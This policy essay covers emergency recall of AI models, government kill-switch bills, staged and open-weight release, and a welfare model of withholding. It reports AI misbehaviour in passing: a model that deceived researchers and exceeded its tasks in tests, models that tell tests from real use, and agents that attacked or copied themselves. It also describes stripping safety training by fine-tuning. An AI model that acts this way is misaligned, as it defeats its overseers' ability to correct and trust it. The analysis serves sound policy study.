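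Lieu argues that the matter is urgent because "advanced closed-weight models" are already hacking other companies (the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)). An order would be most effective for these models, but the example somewhat weakens his argument. OpenAI could already stop its agents and failed to do so mainly because it misjudged the warnings. A legal power over OpenAI would have helped only if an official had known about the June alert and judged it better than OpenAI's staff did.

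### Error and political abuse

An official can be wrong about how dangerous a model is. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that every model, like all software, will have vulnerabilities that need fixing, and warns that the government could shut down an American lab whenever anyone claims to have found one. The vulnerability report in June came from Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models and also builds its own.

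Stricter evidence requirements reduce mistaken shutdowns but delay recalls. Requiring ten deaths instead of five would prevent very few additional mistaken shutdowns, and neither rule prevents the first deaths. A rule based on "emergency" allows early action but leaves the decision to whoever is in charge at the time. The Bureau of AI notes that the outlines of California's plan and the SAFE AI Act do not specify what evidence would be enough.

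Requiring stronger evidence for more severe measures is better than setting one threshold for all of them. Credible evidence of an attack could justify suspending an account or a tool for two days, while a shutdown for all customers would require proof that milder measures had failed or could not work in time. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) recommends that officials identify where an incident originates, the least disruptive way to halt it, who controls that mechanism and how to verify the result. Answering these questions would also keep officials from sending an order to the wrong company. For example, if an agent runs on rented servers, its developer may have no way to switch it off.

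Political abuse is a more serious objection than honest error, because an official acting in bad faith can satisfy a vague test just by claiming it is met. Judge Lin's August ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic shows that the risk is real. Giving the same government the power to order recalls would threaten a company's whole business, and could lead developers to avoid criticising the government or to comply with demands unrelated to safety.

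The appeal in the Kill Switch Act offers limited protection. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, which has no expiry date and stays in force during the review. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and an unanswered request counts as refused. After that the company can go to the D.C. Circuit, which took about five months from Anthropic's opening brief to decide the procurement case. A small developer could go out of business before the court rules.

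Requiring a court's approval first, as Anthropic's draft does, need not delay a recall by months. American federal courts can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side, and such an order normally lasts no more than 14 days. But even a few hours may be too long to wait when an agent is dangerous. Under US surveillance law, the attorney general can authorise surveillance immediately in an emergency but must apply to a special court within seven days. Similarly, a recall order could take effect at once and lapse after a week unless a judge confirms it on the evidence. Under such a law, the government would have had its immediate stop in June, and Anthropic would have seen the government's evidence within days.

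### Lost services and a switch that attackers could seize

A mistaken recall can cause harm in a single afternoon, so an appeal is a poor remedy for customers. CEPA criticises the June order for hurting cyber defenders. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises similar concerns about business continuity under the Kill Switch Act. The bill would address these concerns by requiring the Secretary, when writing the rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and options such as moving customers to a backup or an earlier version.

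That reply works only if the backup exists before the order. Exempting hospitals and power companies would spare them the disruption, but attackers could then try to break into an exempt customer's account, and a faulty model would keep running where a failure does the most harm. An exemption that lasts only long enough to switch to a tested substitute is easier to defend.

The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) objects in its title that a mandatory switch would itself cause a disaster. The strength of this objection depends on what the law requires companies to build. A court order to a developer that hosts its own model gives attackers no new target, because the developer can already block its customers and attackers can already try to take over those controls. A switch that works remotely on other people's machines creates a new target.

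Proposals for controlling chips carry the most risk of this kind. In 2024 the Center for New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would run only with valid authorisation, according to Axios. Under a similar proposal from that year, described by Slashdot, a regulator would periodically renew a digital licence on each chip, and chips with expired licences would slow down or stop. The proposal includes a warning that criminals could exploit the system if it were done badly. Someone who took control of it could disable hospitals' and banks' chips in many countries at once. Requiring several independent organisations to approve a mass shutdown would make such an attack harder, but it would also slow a legitimate shutdown.

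Attackers can imitate even an ordinary legal order. A forged message from Homeland Security, sent at night and threatening fines of $20 million a day, might persuade a nervous employee to take a model offline. Governments and developers can prevent this with little effort by exchanging named contacts and digital signatures in advance, and by having staff confirm any order through a second channel before acting on it.

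## Choosing how to release a model with recall in mind

A recall order can only work on copies that somebody can still stop, and the developer largely determines which copies those will be when it releases the model. It therefore makes sense to release a model in steps, with the hardest to undo last, and to require better evidence before each step.

### Six steps and what each gives up

| Step | What the developer gives up | Evidence to have first |
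|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The option of leaving the model switched off until it understands it | A complete list of copies, tested isolation from the internet, and alerts that somebody answers |
| Vetted users | A shutdown that affects nobody outside the company | Tests for dangerous abilities and unauthorised actions, and a contact for every user |
| Public API | Personal knowledge of who is using the model | Filters that have withstood outside attackers, a rehearsed shutdown and a working substitute |
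| Managed cloud service | Its own view of the use, and its own switch | The cloud company's agreement on how fast it will stop the model and what misuse it will report |
| Private deployment | The power to carry out a stop, except where expiring keys preserve some of it | An inventory of installations, a revocation clause and tests of what customers could do by fine-tuning |
| Open weights | Every response that depends on reaching a copy | Tests of the weights after hostile fine-tuning and without filters, a record of use at earlier steps, and an estimate of what attackers can already do |

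The last column is a judgement based largely on what went wrong in 2025 and 2026. Developers don't have to take the steps in order. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) records that Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss all had public weights on the day they were announced.

Evidence from one step often doesn't carry over to the next. A test of a hosted model measures the model and its filters together, but the filters no longer protect against misuse once users can switch them off. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the affected tests whenever the release mode changes. They sort models into green, yellow and red zones. The developer can publish the weights of a green model, should restrict or stage access to a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one. They also set lower limits for open models, so an ability that is acceptable behind an API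 may be too dangerous to publish. Small increases in risk can also add up over several releases, so a developer that compares each model only with the previous one may never notice that it has crossed a limit.

Commey suggests that a release decision should state in advance what would reopen it, such as new foreign weights or evidence that users are removing safeguards. The developer of a hosted model can act on what the new review finds, but if the weights are already public, the review can only change what the developer does with its next model.

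### A fault found before release: GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled it in September over safety concerns, before customers had the model. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help. That ability would have made the model's overreach more dangerous, since a model that exceeds its instructions can do more damage when nobody is watching each step.

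The decision was less disruptive than a recall would have been, because no customer had built anything on the model and no cloud company had a copy to switch off. OpenAI had also launched GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna that month, so it still had new products to sell. A company with only one model ready might have been less persuaded by the evidence.

A developer that cancels a launch can still use the model internally, and a model without customers can still do harm, as the research prototype that attacked Hugging Face in July did. Passing a safety test is weaker evidence about a model than failing one. Tse and colleagues point out that leading models increasingly tell tests apart from real use, so a model that deceives people might behave well until after its release. The developer would then need a recall, whose value depends on how long the dangerous copies would otherwise stay in use.

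### What the ability to recall is worth

A simple formula gives a rough value:

expected harm = chance of a grave flaw × harm per month × exposure

Exposure is the number of months of use, with each month weighted by the share of copies still running. If all copies run for one month and half of them run for a second month, exposure is 1.5 months.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 100 chance of a serious flaw that would cause $100 million of harm a month with every copy in use. Each month of exposure then adds $1 million of expected harm. If an API recall takes one month, exposure is 1 month. With private deployments, suppose all copies run for the first month and 30 percent run for another five. Exposure is then 1 + (0.3 × 5) = 2.5 months. If open copies stay dangerous for 24 months, exposure is 24 months.

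The expected harm is therefore $1 million for the API, $2.5 million for private deployment and $24 million for open weights. On these invented figures, publishing the weights would have to benefit society by at least $23 million more than offering the API. Testing is also worth much more before an open release, because halving the chance of a flaw saves $12 million with open weights and $500,000 with an API.

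The formula treats all copies alike, but the people who keep a recalled model are more likely to misuse it, so the private and open figures may be too low. The formula also assumes that a flaw does the same harm every month. That harm may fall if defenders patch the systems that attackers target, or rise if attackers get better at using the model.

Now suppose another developer publishes an equally capable open model after three months. From then on, attackers who have lost the first model can use the second, so recalling the first prevents little further harm. Only the first three months count toward the harm that the original release added. Exposure falls from 24 to 3 for open weights, and to 1 + (0.3 × 2) = 1.6 for private deployments.

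| Release | No open substitute | Substitute after 3 months | Substitute after 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Private deployment | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Open weights | 24 | 3 | 7 |
| Months saved by choosing an API over open weights | 23 | 2 | 6 |

Timing can further reduce the benefit of a recall. If criminals began using the flaw two months after release and the recall then took a month, the recall would finish just as the substitute appeared, three months after release.

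This discount applies only if the substitute has the same dangerous ability, as Kimi K2.7 apparently did for the software flaws behind the recall of Fable 5. It doesn't apply to a fault found in only one model. For example, a rival's open model might match GPT-6.1 Astra's abilities without sharing its tendency to deceive people, in which case recalling Astra would keep its full value.

The harm continues after three months through the other model, whose developer may have used the same argument to justify publishing it. The developer of the best open model has the weakest claim to the discount, because no publicly available model can replace it until a rival catches up.

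### How far open models lag behind

Estimates of how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones in late 2026 run from about two months to ten, depending on what they measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model that scored as well on a general index of ability. When Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

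| Source | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability | 4 to 7 months |

The research group Epoch AI estimated the general lag at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, so the gap has not been closing steadily. The cyber figures matter more for a recall over hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* bases its estimate of six to seven months on Z.AI's GLM-5.3. The estimate dates from October 16, before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, and the gap may have narrowed since. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

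*How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private questions. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. If so, a new open model may be less useful to an attacker as a substitute for a recalled model than its scores on public benchmarks suggest.

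An attacker also has to be able to run the substitute. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) to run Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Most attackers would therefore depend on a hosting company, which can cut them off.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that open models had made it pointless to debate restricting Anthropic's most capable model. That goes too far if the cyber lag is still around six months, because a recall completed in one month would leave defenders about five months to repair systems before the public had an equivalent tool. This lag supports delaying the release of a model's weights much more strongly than it supports keeping the model closed permanently.

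### What can partly replace recall

Since nobody can withdraw an open model, its developer has to prevent as much harm as possible before publishing it. In August 2025, AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* rated two measures among the most important: removing dangerous material from the training data and letting outside auditors alter the model as an attacker would.

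Filtering the training data aims to keep the model from learning dangerous knowledge at all. In research by AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, filtering was more than ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training, and it did not significantly reduce the model's performance. Casper and colleagues describe a filter that used less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents.

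Casper and colleagues report that filtering has substantially reduced models' knowledge of biological risks, but that one attempt on OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering seems to work when developers remove a whole field of science, but less well when they target a narrow topic or a general tendency such as producing toxic text. Hacking may be the hardest case, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A filter thorough enough to stop a model from writing exploits might also make the model useless for finding and fixing flaws.

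Tse and colleagues note that even after successful filtering, a model can still use dangerous material that it finds with a search tool or receives in a prompt. A user with a virologist's notes, for example, could supply the missing information, although most criminals don't have such notes.

Tamper resistance, which aims to make a trained model hard to alter, is much less reliable so far. AISI found that people could undo the methods of 2025 in minutes, using only dozens of training examples. Some methods try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but Tse and colleagues cite tests in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading versions. A newer approach confines selected abilities to separate parts of the model during training, so the developer can leave those parts out of the public release. If this worked on a large model, attackers would not find those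 abilities there to unlock, but researchers have shown it only on small ones.

Because these defences may fail, a developer needs to know what its model could do without them. In a hostile fine-tuning test, a skilled team removes the model's refusals, trains it further on a dangerous subject and measures what it can then do. OpenAI tested gpt-oss in this way before publishing it. Testing with prompts gives only a lower limit on the danger, since somebody who alters the model may get much more out of it. The fine-tuning test raises that limit, but it is still a lower limit because a later attacker could have better data or more computing power than the testers.

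Some open models will help with dangerous tasks without being altered. In tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Skilled people can remove refusals, but refusals would still stop some casual users, so a developer that omits them gives up a protection that is easy to add.

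Staged release gives the developer a period in which recall still works. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and published the largest version 264 days later. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 only eleven days after opening the model to hosted users in July 2026. It offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API on October 23 and promised to release the weights by November 4 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

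Twelve days would have been enough to notice GPT-4o's excessive flattery, which OpenAI noticed in about three days, but not the false police tip, which Anthropic took two months to detect and report. Promising a date also makes a release harder to stop, because customers and hosting companies start preparing for the weights. Moonshot had commercial reasons to hurry. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run short of computing capacity. Publishing the weights would let other companies run the model on their own machines.

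Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages that depended on tests. According to Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.AI, the company first gave access to vetted security partners, then opened the model more widely through its API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Tying release to tests is better than setting a fixed date, but it did not prevent the public from getting a model with a serious cyber ability. In October, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

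### The case for open weights

A recall can harm users as well as protect them, depending on who orders it and why. Anyone who relied on Fable 5 in June 2026 lost it because of a dispute between an American company and its government. A hospital that runs an open model on its own machines doesn't face that risk. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns that keeping open models permanently behind closed ones would leave users, businesses and researchers dependent on a few large companies. The guest essay also argues that running a model locally protects private data technically, while a hosted service can only promise to protect it.

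The US government also wants the same independence. Under a national security memorandum of June 2026, which Commey summarises, federal agencies must prevent suppliers or adversaries from disabling or substantially changing the systems that agencies use on missions. An agency that follows the memorandum has to reject a supplier-controlled off switch, which would make an emergency recall quick.

Open weights also let outsiders study a model's internal workings, repeat a developer's safety tests and look for faults that the developer missed or chose not to disclose. Casper and colleagues, who devote most of their paper to the dangers of open models, say that the release of DeepSeek-R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the leading ones. Researchers can't do much of this work through an API. Vetted researchers could do some of it under a private agreement, but the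 developer would then decide who got access.

Open-weight release has broad industry support. Microsoft's joint statement with Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and many other companies, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues that open models strengthen competition and that relying on a few closed ones creates single points of failure. Many of the signers sell the chips or cloud services that open models run on. They acknowledge that developers lose control of released weights, but argue that defenders need abilities comparable to those of attackers.

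Hugging Face's response to the July intrusion is a recent example of that need. The company had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. It first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but they refused requests containing real attack commands and malicious code, apparently because their safeguards could not distinguish a victim's evidence from an attacker's request. Hugging Face completed the work with GLM 5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence away from outside companies. SaferAI counted GLM 5.2's processing of offensive cyber material as a safety failure, but this behaviour was probably part of what made the model useful here.

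The case supports having a self-hosted model ready more clearly than it supports publishing one. Commey, who recounts it, notes that Hugging Face did not name the commercial models or run a matched comparison, so nobody knows how often such refusals happen or how quickly a provider could have lifted them. Emergency responders could instead receive a private copy in advance, or a provider could give identified responders an emergency mode with fewer restrictions. Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted systems, with a vetted self-hosted model as a fallback. But an emergency mode would have required a provider to respond quickly during an attack, whereas responders could use GLM 5.2 without asking anyone.

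AI Frontiers argues more generally that developers are only one line of defence in preventing harm. Others can stop it further along, as when a bank blocks a payment or a biology company refuses to supply a dangerous material. The essay concludes that open release should be the default unless there is good evidence of a risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. The argument is sound where those other defences work, but it rests partly on the claim that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". That claim was tenable in August 2025, but it is hard to maintain after the Firefox results and the self-copying agents of 2026.

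### Whom withholding a model delays

Those who favor withholding an AI model say this gives defenders time to prepare, while those who favor publishing it say attackers will soon find another. Commey includes both claims in a mathematical model that compares social welfare under four policies a developer could choose: keeping access controlled, giving the AI model to selected defenders before publishing it, publishing it at once with removable safeguards, or publishing it with minimal restrictions.

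The model has three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can steal a model, copy its abilities or find a foreign equivalent. Defenders have fewer ways of doing so. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Commey assumes that each of the first two groups has a constant chance per unit of time of finding an adequate substitute, independently of the other:

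chance of having a substitute after t years = 1 − e^(−λt)

The rate λ is higher for a group that finds substitutes faster. In Commey's baseline it is 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After a year under controlled access, adversaries have a 61 percent chance of having a substitute and defenders a 50 percent chance, so withholding the model has delayed defenders more than the adversaries it was meant to stop.

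That alone doesn't justify publication. Opportunistic attackers have almost no other route to the model, so publishing it gives them nearly all of its ability. Safeguards that experts can remove still deter some of these attackers. The policy comparison also subtracts a one-time penalty from both open policies because nobody can recall published copies.

A head start for defenders helps only if they put protections in place before the adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. For a window of T years, Commey gives the chance as:

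chance of a head start = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)T))

Here λ is the adversaries' rate and μ is the rate at which selected defenders deploy protection. The baseline sets μ at 2.5 a year, which means deployment takes about five months on average. A 264-day window, like the interval before the full GPT-2 release, would give a 66 percent chance of success. If Moonshot had reserved Kimi K3's eleven-day window for defenders, the chance would have been about 7 percent. Most defenders need more than eleven days just to test and install a patch.

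Commey calculates welfare for the baseline in arbitrary units, where higher is better, and then varies thirteen of the inputs over 2,048 combinations.

| Policy | Welfare in the baseline | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Defenders first, then open weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

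The best policy in the baseline is to give defenders the model for 1.72 years before publishing it, though immediate release with safeguards scores almost as well. Controlled access does best when opportunistic misuse is severe and adversaries are slow to find substitutes. It is the best policy in 38.2 percent of the combinations in the quarter with the most misuse, compared with 2.5 percent in the quarter with the least.

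Commey chose the inputs to illustrate how the arguments work and did not estimate them from data, so the shares in the table are not probabilities. With wider ranges for the inputs, controlled access wins in 32.3 percent of combinations and safeguarded open weights in 33.4 percent.

The cost of losing recall is particularly uncertain. Commey sets it at 0.38 for a release with safeguards. Controlled access trails that policy by about 0.35 in the baseline, so raising the cost to about 0.73 would reverse their order, but the main set of combinations only goes up to 0.65. A reader who thinks an open model might help cause a catastrophe could reasonably choose a much higher figure, and Commey's model can't be used to refute that choice because it takes the social cost of a catastrophe as an input.

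It is still useful for deciding what to measure. A developer that says withholding a model gives defenders time should estimate how soon each group could find a substitute and how quickly defenders could use the delay. A developer that says openness helps defenders should count the protections that defenders have actually installed. Neither developer is impartial, because hosting a model protects subscription income, while publishing one can undercut a competitor or make the model an industry standard. In both cases, other people bear much of the harm.

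### Keeping the most dangerous models closed

Some proposals would prevent developers from publicly releasing the weights of their most capable models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) divides models into three tiers. Models for learning could have open weights and anonymous users. Models for research and development would come with identity checks and monitoring that tighten as the models become more capable. The most capable models would be available only to vetted organisations, with every use traceable to someone and no public download.

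A model's tier would depend on its abilities, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record. If these indicate different tiers, the highest would apply. A moderately capable agent could therefore belong in the top tier if it can acquire computing resources or start other agents. Toh and Jain prefer to have independent evaluators, rather than developers, set the boundaries between tiers.

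They mainly argue that testing an open model reveals little about the versions others make from it. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for under $200. People can use the altered model without any new approval, and whoever altered it can change it again. The provider of a hosted model can at least detect an attempt to do the same through its fine-tuning service and cut off the customer.

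A release rule should consider what attackers can already get as well as what the model can do. Two models with equal scores may deserve different treatment if attackers can already get an equivalent of only one. If a model could help design a pathogen and no public model could, keeping it closed might achieve a great deal, even if it stayed closed for only six months.

The tiers would also need support abroad. If American evaluators put a model in the top tier and a Chinese company published an equal one three months later, the rule would have delayed the publication of such a model by three months and moved some users to the Chinese one. That delay may be worthwhile, but the case for a permanent ban depends on other countries adopting one too.

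Defenders could have an option besides a public download or an API that may refuse their requests. A developer could install a top-tier model, without the filters that hindered Hugging Face, on the machines of a hospital network or an incident-response team, and protect the weights with expiring keys. The defenders could analyse an attack in private, and the developer could still end the use of a faulty copy within days. The defenders would still depend on the developer, so a team that has to keep working through a recall would also need a second model that the developer can't turn off.
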